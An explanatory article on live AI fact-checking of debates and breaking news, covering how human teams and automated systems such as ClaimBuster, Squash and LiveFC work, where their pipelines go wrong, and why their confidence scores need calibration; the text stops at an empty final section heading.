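# Calibrated confidence in live AI fact-checking

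## What live fact-checking is and why confidence matters

Live fact-checking means judging factual claims while the speech, debate or news event is still going on. In most fact-checking, a journalist picks a statement, finds the data behind it, asks the speaker's office for its source, and publishes a judgement hours or days later, when many people who heard the statement have stopped thinking about it. Live checking gives the same audience the correction at roughly the time they hear the claim. Human teams have done this at election debates for years. AI systems can now do large parts of the job too. They transcribe the speech, pick out the factual claims, search for evidence and give a judgement, sometimes in under a minute. An editor or viewer then has to decide how far to trust that judgement, with almost no time to look into it.

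### Claims, verdicts and confidence

In fact-checking, a claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. "Hospital waiting lists fell last year" is a claim, but "This country deserves better" is not, because no data could settle it. Fact-checkers look for check-worthy claims, which matter enough to the public to justify the effort of checking them. Their judgement on a claim is called a verdict. The basic verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", although many organisations use their own labels.

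An AI system can attach a confidence score to a verdict, which is its estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. Weather forecasts work in much the same way. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day is dry, nobody can tell from that day alone whether she made a mistake, because an 80% forecast allows for some dry days. Her forecasts have to be judged over all the days on which she said 80%. If it rained on about 80% of those days, her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matches her actual accuracy. If it rained on only 55%, she is overconfident. A fact-checking system is overconfident in the same way if it gives verdicts 80% confidence and only 55% of them are right, and its errors can damage a candidate's reputation.

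An editor needs confidence scores that are well calibrated and also higher where the system is usually right than where it tends to fail. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Likewise, a system that gets 70% of its verdicts right could print 70% beside every one, but the scores would not show an editor which verdicts were more likely to be wrong.

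A fact-checking system abstains when it declines to give a true or false verdict on a claim. Its coverage is the share of claims on which it does give one. A system that hears 50 claims and gives verdicts on 30 has a coverage of 60%. If 27 of those 30 verdicts are right, its selective accuracy (accuracy on only the claims it chose to answer) is 90%. A system can raise its selective accuracy by answering only the easy claims, so a vendor's accuracy figure means little unless the vendor also reports coverage. A system can also hold a claim, which means delaying the verdict to gather more evidence, whereas abstaining leaves the claim unanswered for good.

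Calibration matters more in live fact-checking than elsewhere, in large part because of the volume of claims. Verum Signal, a company that rates political claims automatically, rated 1,212 claims from 25 US debates in the autumn of 2026, or about 48 per debate, according to its *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026). A system that was right 95% of the time would still get two or three claims wrong per debate, in public and about named candidates. With calibrated scores, an editor could publish the verdicts at 98%, ask a colleague to check the ones at 75%, drop the rest, and estimate how many errors would get through. The same routine would let more errors through if the scores were badly calibrated, but it would look just as careful.

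### Debates, breaking news and chatbots

How hard it is to be right, and to know it, depends a lot on the setting.

Candidates in a televised debate repeat many claims they have made before. In 2024, Katie Sanders of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation run by the Poynter journalism institute, told Poynter that the secret of checking in real time is that politicians repeat themselves on big stages. The evidence, such as an official statistic, a voting record or an earlier fact-check, usually exists before the debate starts. Fact-checkers have to find it quickly and judge whether it fits what the candidate has just said.

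Breaking news is different because the evidence may not exist yet. In the first hour after an explosion or a shooting, nobody has published a reliable account, and the early accounts contradict one another. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) describe the problem as one of sparse and changing evidence with only hours to decide, and point out that some claims have no settled answer to compare a verdict against. They argue that few earlier systems had faced those conditions. To test their own system, they hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims that were less than a day old, though even a day is a long time for a rolling news channel. A confidence score that is well calibrated on debate claims could easily be far too high on breaking news, since the system may find several pages that agree only because they all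 copied the same early rumour.

Some viewers and readers also ask a chatbot themselves during a debate or news event, as many X users do with Grok. No editor checks the answer before they see it, and their question may leave out the speaker, the date or the qualification that made the original statement true. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an Anchor Change newsletter, puts the chance of a materially flawed answer to a question about the US midterms at 90%. It draws on testing by Forum AI, which collected more than 12,500 expert judgements of answers from four leading chatbots. The newsletter's author is one of Forum AI's experts. The figure counts a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, as well as factual error, so it does not mean that 90% of answers were false. It is also not an error rate for verdicts on particular claims.

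### How a human team checks a debate

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes its live work in unusual detail in *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025). Its main example is the first televised debate of the UK general election campaign, between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on 4 June 2024. Half of the editorial team watched together in a south London office, and the rest followed the same feed from home.

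The team had done most of the work before the Sunak–Starmer debate began. Before any live event, it compiles a shared document of claims it has checked before and expects to hear again, each with the verdict, the sources and some background. During the 2024 campaign, more than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers maintained one such document, adding to it as the parties adopted new talking points. By polling day, a month after the debate, it had reached 22,785 words.

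Once a debate begins, the team moves to a second document, where normally at least four people, and sometimes as many as ten, work at once. One of them enters each potentially checkable claim in its own row, helped by a running transcript from Full Fact's AI tools. The tools also send an alert when a claim looks like one made before, and the team handles the flagged claims first. Several fact-checkers work down the rows, adding notes or a verdict and marking the claims that seem worth covering. At least two editors choose what to write up and review the copy. At least two people besides the writer normally review everything Full Fact publishes. The team publishes the results as short social media posts or longer paragraphs for live blogs, while another colleague looks for chances to ask the politician's staff for a correction.

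On 4 June this produced more than 20 posts during the debate. Full Fact attributes the pace partly to quick thinking but mainly to preparation. The team can usually give an immediate verdict on a fresh claim only because someone already knows which table from the Office for National Statistics or NHS England holds the answer. Truly new claims take more research. When Liz Truss told the Conservative conference in 2022 that she was the first prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school, a fact-checker began contacting her predecessors' old schools and established that Theresa May had attended hers after it became a comprehensive. A team could not do this for every claim in a debate.

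Human fact-checkers also abstain often. An editor who is not satisfied with a row in the document can leave it unpublished. Comparing Verum Signal's average of 48 rated claims with the 20-odd posts a human team publishes gives a rough idea of how many claims the team passes over, although the debates differ in format and a post may not correspond to exactly one claim. A machine that gives a verdict on everything it hears is therefore attempting something the human team does not, and it may also need a way to withhold a verdict.

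Staff time limits how often anyone can work this way. Full Fact covered nine debates and other television events during the 2024 campaign, and it checks most of the weekly Prime Minister's Questions sessions in the House of Commons. It says it does not always have the resources to prepare and staff live checks as it would like.

### From ClaimBuster to language models

Attempts to automate live fact-checking predate today's chatbots. During a Republican presidential debate in October 2015, PolitiFact asked its followers to tweet statements they wanted checked, while a program called ClaimBuster processed the live transcript and automatically tweeted claims to check. Naeemul Hassan, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Arlington, had built it with collaborators including Bill Adair, a co-founder of PolitiFact. ClaimBuster scored each sentence for check-worthiness and picked out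 those with high scores, including one candidate's remark that the Great Wall of China is 13,000 miles long, but it did not judge whether they were true (First Draft, 2015).

Hassan, Adair and their colleagues treated ClaimBuster as one part of what they called the "Holy Grail" of fact-checking, a complete system that would spot a claim as the speaker made it, compare it with a large, up-to-date database of checked facts, and return an accurate verdict within a few seconds. They thought this needed fundamental breakthroughs in several areas. First Draft doubted that the partial version had much of a market in journalism, since a newsroom that bought it would get a list of claims but still need somebody to check them.

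For some years, the most natural next step was claim matching, which means finding an earlier fact-check that answers the claim just made. Squash, a Duke University program that PolitiFact covered in 2022, did this for politicians on video. Matching copies the human team's method and, like that method, cannot help with a claim that no one has checked. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, eased this limit because they can read evidence they have just retrieved from the web and give a verdict on a claim that isn't in any database. By 2024, research systems such as LiveFC had joined all the steps together. TIME reported that a commercial tool called Facticity checked almost 250 claims in near real time during a US presidential debate that year. Its maker, AI Seer, claimed 92% accuracy for the tool in general.

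The models have improved a great deal since. In November 2026, Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, had an AI agent check 82 photographs from X overnight. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he judged the results better than all but a very few people could manage. Many of the agent's checks relied on older fact-checks, which Caulfield considers normal because he thinks most fact-checking is rehashing. The agent had all night, whereas a debate allows only seconds or minutes, and the speaker has usually moved to another subject by then.

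### Who used AI live in 2025 and 2026

The newsrooms and fact-checkers known to have used AI during live events mostly used it to list claims for people to check, which it did faster than people could. This is roughly what First Draft thought they would not want.

Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 is the best-documented broadcast example. Radio Moldova's *Fact-checking at the heart of Moldova 1's election debates* announced that the public television channel would hold a debate every evening from 21 to 26 September, with experts checking the candidates' statements in real time and a live "Checkaton" afterwards to go through the results. Radio Moldova's *Election debates on Moldova 1 TV* confirms that the first debate took place, although only two of the four invited candidates turned up. Neither report mentions AI, but *Spot emerging narratives before they're news*, by the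 vendor Factiverse, states that its software extracted 368 claims in real time from six Moldovan debates in one week for the fact-checking team Stop Fals, which was on television minutes after each debate ended. The dates and the number of debates fit Moldova 1's series, though Factiverse does not name the channel. In both accounts, people judged the claims and presented their findings after the debate.

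The Norwegian company Factiverse also lists Tjekdet, a Danish fact-checker with a team of five, which used its software to follow a 12-hour parliamentary debate. Tjekdet's editor says the software's transcript was almost 95% accurate and that it caught claims the team had missed. Factiverse names Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, as a daily user, but the evidence for live use there is thinner. In an interview with Alston in *From Stateless Teen to Tech Founder*, Factiverse's chief executive, Maria Amelie, described work in progress to help NRK analyse television debates in real time ahead of Norway's September elections, which does not establish that anything appeared on screen. Amelie also said that the product labelled claims "disputed" or "supported" rather than true or false, and that it used classic machine learning and no generative AI, so live AI fact-checking does not always involve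 a chatbot-style model.

Full Fact's tools have probably spread furthest. By Full Fact's count, more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use them daily, and they process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Much of that is general media monitoring rather than live checking. For instance, *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* describes how Full Fact used the tools to follow claims on social media during the UK's 2026 elections. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* reports that 13 of 15 fact-checkers surveyed in the Arab Fact-Checking Network said the tools had significantly sped up their work, and that the network's members lost access to them when Google cut its funding in 2025.

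Two fact-checkers had tools for newsrooms to use in the 2026 elections, but it is not clear how many newsrooms took up either offer. Full Fact offered its tools to American newsrooms before the midterms, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. In Brazil, Aos Fatos built a tool that matches live audio to its past checks and alerts journalists and interviewers. Paris Peace Forum's *Fact Match* (2026) describes the tool as tested internally and due for use in that year's presidential election.

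The US midterm debates had both kinds of checking, sometimes on the same night. PolitiFact worked with local newsrooms, and *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races* (Sanders, 2026) describes these partnerships as its most extensive set so far. PolitiFact checked a Massachusetts Senate primary debate in real time with the station WCVB (*Live fact-check*, 2026) and the Maine Senate debate of 8 October with WMTW (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Neither announcement mentions using AI to check claims. Verum Signal rated the Maine debate automatically and lists 63 claims from it.

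Verum Signal comes closest to the system that ClaimBuster's makers had in mind. It covered most of its 25 debates as they aired. The company's *Live press conferences, claim by claim*, which describes a sister service, calls the method "Automated", puts the usual time from claim to evidence at under a minute, and mentions no person approving a rating before it appears. Each claim gets a verdict, a one-line summary and the sources. The system can abstain by rating a claim "Not verifiable", but the format includes no confidence score. Flagged ratings are reviewed after each debate, and these reviews changed 43 of the season's 1,212 ratings. That 3.5% is not an error rate, because it leaves out mistakes in ratings that were never flagged.

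Those ratings appeared on Verum Signal's own site. The stations it lists broadcast the debates, but there is no sign that any of them showed the ratings to viewers. There is no known case of a broadcaster airing AI verdicts in 2025 or 2026 without a person reviewing them first. However, the evidence covers only a few countries and relies heavily on what organisations chose to publish about themselves, so a station somewhere may well have done it.

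## How a live system turns speech into a verdict

*LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a research system that runs the audio of a debate through a chain of models and lists each claim within seconds, with its speaker, a verdict and the evidence. The researchers published almost every step and setting, so readers can trace where the verdicts come from and how they go wrong. Setty works at the University of Stavanger and at Factiverse, the company whose software Tjekdet uses. LiveFC's models are old, but any system that checks speech through a transcript still has to do most of the same jobs, and each job starts from the output of the one before.

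In an invented example, a candidate says of her rival, a former interior minister, "When he ran the department, violent crime went up 15%, at least in the cities." The rival starts talking before she has finished.

### From sound to text

LiveFC receives the broadcast as a stream of short audio segments. A small model called a voice activity detector removes the parts it classifies as silence or noise. Whisper-large-v3, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, turns the rest into text with timestamps. If it transcribes the candidate's "15%" as "50%", the later steps can all work perfectly and still refute a claim she never made.

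The usual measure of such errors is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed audio to eleven transcription systems in October and November 2026. Most scored between about 4% and 10% on English that one speaker read aloud in a quiet room. Even at a 5% error rate, a 20-word claim would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error if errors fell at random.

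Many of those errors do no harm. The word error rate gives a lost "not" the same weight as an added "um", as *SMART* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how many claims have changed their meaning. Some evidence suggests that a large share of errors affect the words a fact-checker needs. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), nearly half of the wrong-word errors were on content words, which include names and numbers. In *OSynth* (2026), names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the errors extracted from meeting transcripts. Names are also rare. They were only 183 of the 10,776 words in the English test by Mansoor and colleagues, so a system could get many of them wrong and still score well.

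The voice activity detector can cause words to go missing from the transcript. Missing words are harder to notice than wrong ones because the transcript shows no gap. When Mansoor and colleagues put a detector in front of Whisper, Whisper's word error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, although the same setup had an error rate of only about 1% on normal studio speech. Debaters rarely whisper, so the problem is probably limited to muttered asides and voices that drop at the end of a sentence.

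Accuracy also depends on who is talking. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech-recognition models on about 43,000 recordings. Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, and about half of those errors were extra words nobody had said. Many were repetitions, which are easy to spot, but in one case "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens", which reads like a normal sentence. A newer model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, did better, with error rates of 4.4% to 8.0% across six accents. But its error rate was 8.5% for Black American speakers and 2.8% for white speakers reading the same set of sentences. If two candidates in a debate differed that much, the system would get one candidate's words wrong about three times as often, and viewers couldn't tell this from its verdicts.

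### Who said it

While Whisper produces the text, a second part of LiveFC works out who is speaking, a task called diarization. Every half second, a neural network processes the latest five seconds of audio and estimates the probability that each speaker is talking. LiveFC keeps only the speakers who score above 0.65.

The network's labels apply only within those five seconds, so "speaker 1" in one stretch of audio may be "speaker 2" in the next. LiveFC therefore converts each voice into a list of numbers and compares it with the stored average for every voice so far. It assigns the voice to the closest match, but never matches two voices from the same five seconds to the same stored speaker. If the distance to every stored voice is greater than 0.75, it creates a new speaker. LiveFC might mistake a candidate who started shouting for a new speaker if this limit were lower, or merge two candidates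 with similar voices if it were higher. It then uses the timestamps to attach a speaker to each piece of text.

This works well when people take turns. In *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), audio-based labels were right for 91.7% of 60 hand-checked utterances. Interruptions are much harder. In *MS-Bench*, He, Zi and colleagues (2026) tested seven multi-speaker systems, mostly on Chinese and English recordings, and compared speech with no overlap to speech where somebody else was talking for at least half the time. Heavy overlap raised word error rates by 27 to 39 percentage points. The systems usually detected that someone was speaking, but they credited only 31% to 63% of the overlapping speech to the right person. The worst affected was a pipeline built on pyannote, the toolkit that LiveFC also uses, although in a newer version. Changes of speaker caused some wrong attributions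 even without overlap.

In the invented example, the rival interrupts as the candidate says "at least in the cities". The transcript may omit those words, or LiveFC may attribute them to the rival. Either way, the recorded claim is broader than the one she made. A wrong speaker label can also change the claim itself by changing who "I", "we" and "my opponent" refer to.

Some newer models transcribe speech and label speakers in a single step, including MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize-Pro, the best system He and colleagues tested. Its error rate, which counts words credited to the wrong speaker as errors, was 22%, about half the pyannote pipeline's 43%. But VibeVoice-ASR, another single model, also scored 43%, and *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) reports that it did significantly worse than modular systems on overlapping speech. In one of that paper's meeting datasets, the 32% of segments with overlap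 accounted for about 90% of all errors. He and colleagues also gave the models long recordings, up to 90 minutes at a time for MOSS, so a live version with a few seconds of context might do worse. A broadcaster could avoid much of the problem by feeding the system each candidate's microphone separately.

### Making a sentence stand alone

People don't speak in self-contained claims. "He ran the department" is useless as a search query, so LiveFC splits the transcript into sentences and has a language model, Mistral-7b, rewrite each one. It prompts the model to use more formal wording, replace pronouns and vague dates with what they refer to, and remove redundant text, while keeping quotations as close to the original as possible. The example might become "Violent crime rose 15% while Smith was interior minister." This version is easier to check but omits the qualifier about cities, perhaps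 because the model treated it as redundant. If crime rose in the cities and fell elsewhere, the rewrite has turned a fair claim into a false one.

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) checks spoken statements about traffic law and allergies against official texts. It passes on the raw transcript because a rewriting model can change a claim before anyone checks it. Just before the verdict, a model does restate the claim, but it is told to keep every "not", "only" and number. The restatement then appears beside a quotation from the rule, so a person could compare the two. Political debate probably needs more rewriting, because many debate claims, unlike a traffic-stop claim such as "you can't search my car without a warrant", don't make sense on their own.

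Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* that a transcript is a poor basis for checking conversation. Speakers build claims over several turns, and listeners recognise sarcasm largely from the voice. "Oh, crime fell every single year he was in charge" could be sarcastic, but it looks sincere in a transcript, so the system may refute a claim the speaker was mocking.

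In *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues*, the same researchers (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) tested part of this argument by training models to tell true claims from false ones in 1,000 artificial conversations. They measured how often a model would rank a random true claim above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. A text model scored 0.75 on the claim alone, 0.78 with the two sentences before it, and 0.82 with the whole conversation. So earlier dialogue seems to help, and a live system has access to it. Adding audio did not consistently improve on the text. But the models did not look up evidence and the voices were synthetic, so this result is a poor guide to whether audio would help a real system recognise a sneer.

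### Choosing what to check

A classifier then labels each rewritten sentence as check-worthy or not and passes on only the check-worthy ones. LiveFC uses XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a small language model that V and Setty trained on labelled sentences from ClaimBuster, the CheckThat! academic competition and Factiverse's own product. The classifier can drop an important claim, so that nobody sees a verdict on it. It can also let through an opinion, a joke or a trivial remark, which then gets a verdict it shouldn't have.

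LiveFC's classifier correctly labelled 90 of 100 test sentences as check-worthy or not. GPT-4, which was prompted rather than trained for the task, managed about 70, but that was in 2024 and current models would probably do better. The bigger problem with this test is that 38 of the 100 sentences were check-worthy. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues, 2023) reports that human fact-checkers had checked only about 2% of 34,489 sentences from 53 US political events. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the check-worthy sentences and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. In 1,000 sentences with 20 worth checking, it would pick out 18 of the 20, along with 98 that were not worth checking. The 2% underestimates how many sentences deserve checking, because fact-checkers run out of time, but the true share in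 a debate could still be far below 38%.

The classifier's training data also matters. The first version of CLAIMGATE's filter was trained to distinguish claims from other talk at traffic stops, and when Forcha and colleagues ran it on an unrelated meeting, it flagged 77% of the transcript. After they added everyday conversation to the training data, that fell to 8.7%, and the filter still caught 112 of 117 new traffic claims. But it flagged only 57% of claims about allergies, a new subject. A newsroom that tuned a classifier on election debates might see a similar drop when using it at a public health briefing.

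### From questions to a vote

LiveFC next uses Mistral-7b again, guided by worked examples, to turn each claim into questions for search engines. For a claim that a politician lost his place in the Labour Party because he belonged to the Conservatives, the example questions are whether the party suspended him, and why. Splitting the claim matters because he could have lost his place for another reason. For the crime claim, good questions would cover the figure, the dates and the places. If the questions leave out the cities, the search will probably return national statistics.

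LiveFC sends the questions to Google, Bing, Wikipedia and other sources, including Factiverse's own collection of 280,000 fact-checks. It removes duplicates, and a ranking model orders the rest by relevance to the claim. The output is a set of short passages, which may be about the wrong year or country, or about a person whose name sounds like the one the candidate used. Squash, the earlier program from Duke, also had trouble with misheard sentences.

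Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, shows that a misheard name at this point can lead a system to a wrong answer. Bao had synthetic voices in four accents read out questions, transcribed them with Whisper-large-v3, and compared the answers systems gave from the transcripts with those they gave from the original text. In one question, the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" became "Honourable Peter Vijay", and the simplest system named the wrong film. On the benchmark with the most names, the transcript had a garbled name in 87% to 96% of the cases where transcription turned a right answer into a wrong one. Systems that searched several times, using earlier results to word each search, gave better answers overall but lost more of their accuracy when the transcript was bad. Current AI agents often search this way.

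In the last step, another trained version of XLM-RoBERTa-Large compares the claim with each passage separately and labels each pair "supported" or "refuted". The more common label becomes the verdict, which LiveFC displays with the sources and a short summary of the evidence.

A majority vote corrects occasional misreadings, as long as most of the passages are relevant and independent. If seven news sites have copied the same wrong figure, they get seven votes, and the statistics office that published the right one gets one. The verdict also doesn't show how close the vote was, since 6–5 and 11–0 produce the same result.

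A more basic limitation is that the model has only two labels. V and Setty left out "not enough evidence", reasoning that the ranking step already removes unrelated passages. But a relevant passage may not settle the claim. National crime figures, for example, are relevant to a claim about cities but neither support nor refute it. LiveFC still has to label them as supporting or refuting the claim. It also has no label for partly true claims, a gap that V and Setty acknowledged and planned to fix.

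CLAIMGATE labels a claim "not covered", rather than true or false, whenever the model can't name a rule that settles it. On 141 new traffic-law claims, it was right 80.1% of the time. It made five serious errors, in which it labelled a true claim false or a false one true, against 20 for the same model without any rules. Part of the improvement came from having the model restate the claim, quote the rule and mark whether the two match, then using ordinary code to turn that into a label. When Forcha and colleagues asked the model for the verdict directly, accuracy was about the same but there were 13 serious errors. Most were true claims containing words like "can't" or "only" that the model labelled false. The researchers wrote the test claims themselves, so real speech may well be harder.

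### The 2024 debate test

V and Setty ran LiveFC on the first US presidential debate of 2024, between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It gave verdicts on 691 claims, 352 by Trump and 339 by Biden, which is about 14 times the average of 48 claims per debate that Verum Signal rated in 2026. LiveFC labelled 375 of the 691 claims disputed, its term for refuted. It picked out all 30 claims that PolitiFact checked from the debate, and its verdicts on those 30 had a weighted F1 score of 87.26 out of 100.

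A system that gave a verdict on every sentence would also find all 30, so this result alone doesn't show that LiveFC is good at choosing what to check. V and Setty also say that some of the claims LiveFC picked out were not worth checking. They removed these afterwards and don't say how many there were, but a viewer watching live would have seen them.

The F1 score combines two quantities. For the label "refuted", precision is the share of the system's "refuted" verdicts that PolitiFact agreed with, and recall is the share of the claims PolitiFact found false that the system also refuted. The formula is

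F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and it gives a low score if either quantity is low. Each label gets its own F1. A weighted F1 averages them according to how many claims have each label, whereas a macro F1 counts the labels equally. LiveFC's macro F1 was lower, at 83.92, which means that it did worse on the less common label.

These scores also suggest that the comparison covered fewer than 30 claims. V and Setty report the two F1 scores, an average precision of 82.59 and an average recall of 85.78. No split of 30 claims between two labels produces that recall. A comparison of 23 claims, with 15 of 17 right for one label and 5 of 6 right for the other, reproduces all four figures exactly. The other seven claims may have dropped out because PolitiFact gave them a middle rating such as "Half True", which has no equivalent in LiveFC. If the comparison did cover 23 claims,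 the system got 20 of them right, or 87%. With so few claims, its real accuracy on claims of this kind could plausibly be between about 68% and 95%.

Accuracy was probably below 87% on the other 661 verdicts, because journalists pick claims that are clear, important and possible to settle with evidence, whereas LiveFC gave a true-or-false verdict on everything that got through its classifier. Even at 87% accuracy, about 86 of the 661 verdicts would be wrong.

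V and Setty also tried the verdict step on 38 claims from Factiverse's product, 26 true and 12 false. Their scores imply that it got 28 right, two more than answering "true" every time would have. GPT-4, which is long out of date, got 24. A test of 38 claims can't show much, but it too gives no reason to think that the debate verdicts as a whole were as good as those on the claims PolitiFact chose to check.

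### How errors add up

A chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Suppose that a system transcribes the important words correctly for 95% of claims, names the right speaker for 95%, rewrites 90% faithfully, finds adequate evidence for 85% and draws the right conclusion from it for 90%. These rates are made up, but none of them looks alarming. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all five steps go right is

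0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

or 62%. In a debate with 48 claims, about 18 results would contain an error somewhere.

Real errors are not independent. An interruption damages both the transcribed words and the speaker label, so errors cluster on the same claims and leave more of the other claims error-free. With the same five rates, the share of fully correct results could be as high as 85% if every other error fell on a claim that already had inadequate evidence, or as low as 55% if no two errors fell on the same claim. Clustering raises the overall share of correct results, but it also makes the system least accurate in the most heated exchanges, which are often the ones people want checked.

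The multiplication is also a simplification in other ways. Its result can be too low, because some errors are harmless and, with only two labels, a wrong claim will sometimes get the right verdict by luck. It can also be too high, because developers usually measure each step on clean input. A verdict model that is right 90% of the time on tidy written claims may do much worse on claims taken from a bad transcript, as happened to the question-answering systems that Bao tested. When Forcha and colleagues spoke to CLAIMGATE through a live microphone, mishearings such as "drink white driving" caused more trouble than the step that judged the claims.

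### Why the last step's confidence is too high

The easiest way to add a confidence score to a system like LiveFC is to take a probability from the model that gives the verdict. But that model receives only the rewritten claim and the passages. If the candidate said violent crime rose 15% and the rewritten claim has 50%, the model can give "refuted" a 95% probability and be right about the rewritten claim, but not about what the candidate said. At the rates above, the first four steps all succeed only 69% of the time, so a 95% score from the last step would mean about a 66% chance that the whole result was right (0.69 × 0.95).

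To show an editor which verdicts to doubt, each step has to pass on how uncertain it was about the particular claim. Multiplying every score by 0.69 would correct only the average. LiveFC already computes some of the information it needs but discards it. Its later steps treat a voice that scores 0.66 the same as one that scores 0.99, because both clear the threshold of 0.65. The system could keep that score, along with the distance to the second-closest voice, the relevance of the passages and the split of the vote. Simple code could also check that each number and each "not" in the transcript is still there after the rewrite. Forcha and colleagues note that comparing numbers would have caught one of CLAIMGATE's five serious errors, in which it called a claimed speed limit of 30 correct while quoting a rule that set the limit at 15.

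Transcription is the hardest step to treat this way. Speech-recognition models produce confidence scores, but Chun, Zhang and Lee's position paper cites research showing that these scores don't reliably identify errors. A system could also transcribe the audio several times with some randomness and check whether the verdict changes. Bao tried a version of this, searching with up to five Whisper transcripts of each question, and recovered almost none of the lost accuracy because the same names were wrong in all of them. Agreement between five runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that the words are right. Comparing two different models should work better, since Mansoor and colleagues found clips that only one of their eleven systems failed on. It would not help where all the models fail, as they did on some Arabic dialects.

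A developer would then have to combine these signals into one probability by fitting them to recorded claims whose correct verdicts are known. Such recordings are scarce. Forcha and colleagues wrote their own claims because no labelled recordings of real traffic stops or medical visits were available, and both Bao and Chun's team relied largely on synthetic voices. Newsrooms that check debates could collect labelled recordings more easily because they have the audio and their own verdicts, but those verdicts mainly cover claims that journalists thought worth checking.

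## Matching live claims to earlier fact-checks

If a fact-checker has already judged a candidate's claim, a live system can show that fact-check instead of searching the web and generating a verdict. Full Fact's team does much the same with its prepared document.

Claim matching is usually the fastest way to get a verdict, because the system only has to search a database. It is often also the safest, because a journalist weighed the evidence before the debate began. The system still has to transcribe the claim correctly and pick the right fact-check.

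### How matching works

Most matching systems rely on ClaimReview, a format that fact-checkers use to tag their articles so that software can read them. The tags include the claim, rating, publisher and publication date (Search Engine Land, *A deep dive into the fact check structured data*). Fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles by July 2025, according to Poynter (2025). Google stopped highlighting these articles in its search results that year, but the format is open to anyone, and Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still describes how software can search them.

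The simplest kind of search looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Newer systems use an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists a and b are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom corrects for the lists' lengths. The score is 1 for identical sentences and usually much lower for unrelated ones. The system scores the new claim against every claim in the database and shows the closest fact-check if it scores above a cut-off.

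Raising the minimum score for a match removes wrong matches but also some right ones. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that shows only matches scoring above 40. It also searches with just the first 100 characters of a text, to avoid distant matches. The scores are for ranking, so a score of 40 doesn't mean a match has a 40% chance of being right.

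### Duke University's Squash

Soon after Bill Adair started PolitiFact in 2007, readers told him they wanted its fact-checks to pop up on live television. Twelve years passed before a team at Duke University had a program that could do this, called Squash. As the four-year project ended, Adair (2021) described what the team had learned.

Squash sent clips of a speech or debate to Google's speech-recognition service, used ClaimBuster to filter out sentences without factual claims, and compared the rest with the ClaimReview database. When it found a match, it displayed a summary of the fact-check on the screen. This happened so fast that the team had to slow down the video. Squash often matched Donald Trump's statements about China, the economy and the border wall to the right fact-checks.

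In its first test, Squash matched a sentence of Trump's about men walking on the moon to a Washington Post fact-check about the bureaucracy of getting a road permit, because both contained the word "years". The team thought many bad matches happened because Squash gave too much weight to a single word or number.

Other errors came from faulty transcription. At the 2020 Democratic convention, former Iowa governor Tom Vilsack spoke of "the powerful storm that swept through Iowa last week". The transcript had "Armpit sweat through the last week". Poynter gave a different account at the time, reporting that Squash had matched a fact-check about armpit sweat to Kansas's votes in the convention roll call.

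The team built a tool called Gardener to stop bad matches from reaching viewers. Squash suggested three fact-checks, and an editor picked one or rejected them all. In Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), Adair and his co-director Mark Stencel called the need for human help a "sobering realization". Christopher Guess, the project's lead technologist, didn't expect better algorithms to remove that need. He told Poynter (2021) that 90% accuracy is considered excellent in machine learning, but in political fact-checking one wrong match in ten "fuels the flames even further".

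Gardener couldn't help when Squash found no matches. The number of matches in a speech ranged from none for Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries, to several dozen for Trump, many of them irrelevant. In the team's last test before Adair wrote his account, Squash found only two matches in more than an hour of a Joe Biden news conference. ClaimReview had about 60,000 entries in 2020, and only a third of them were relevant to American politics. The team thought Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on each candidate, on a wide range of topics, so Squash wasn't useful at state and local events.

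The database has since grown to about four times that size, but fewer projects are publishing new fact-checks. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, after a year in which more than 30 stopped publishing and 10 started. The Washington Post has dropped its Fact Checker column, which was one of Squash's three main sources at debates and conventions.

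Viewers could misread the display even when the match was good. Squash was showing an old fact-check of a similar statement, so the team labelled it "Related fact-check". If two candidates had just made competing claims about immigration, viewers couldn't tell which of them the "False" rating was for. The team also kept each fact-check on screen for 15 seconds to give people time to read it. The candidates might make two more claims in that time, and viewers could mistake a correct rating of the first claim for a rating of the third.

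### False matches, near matches and missing matches

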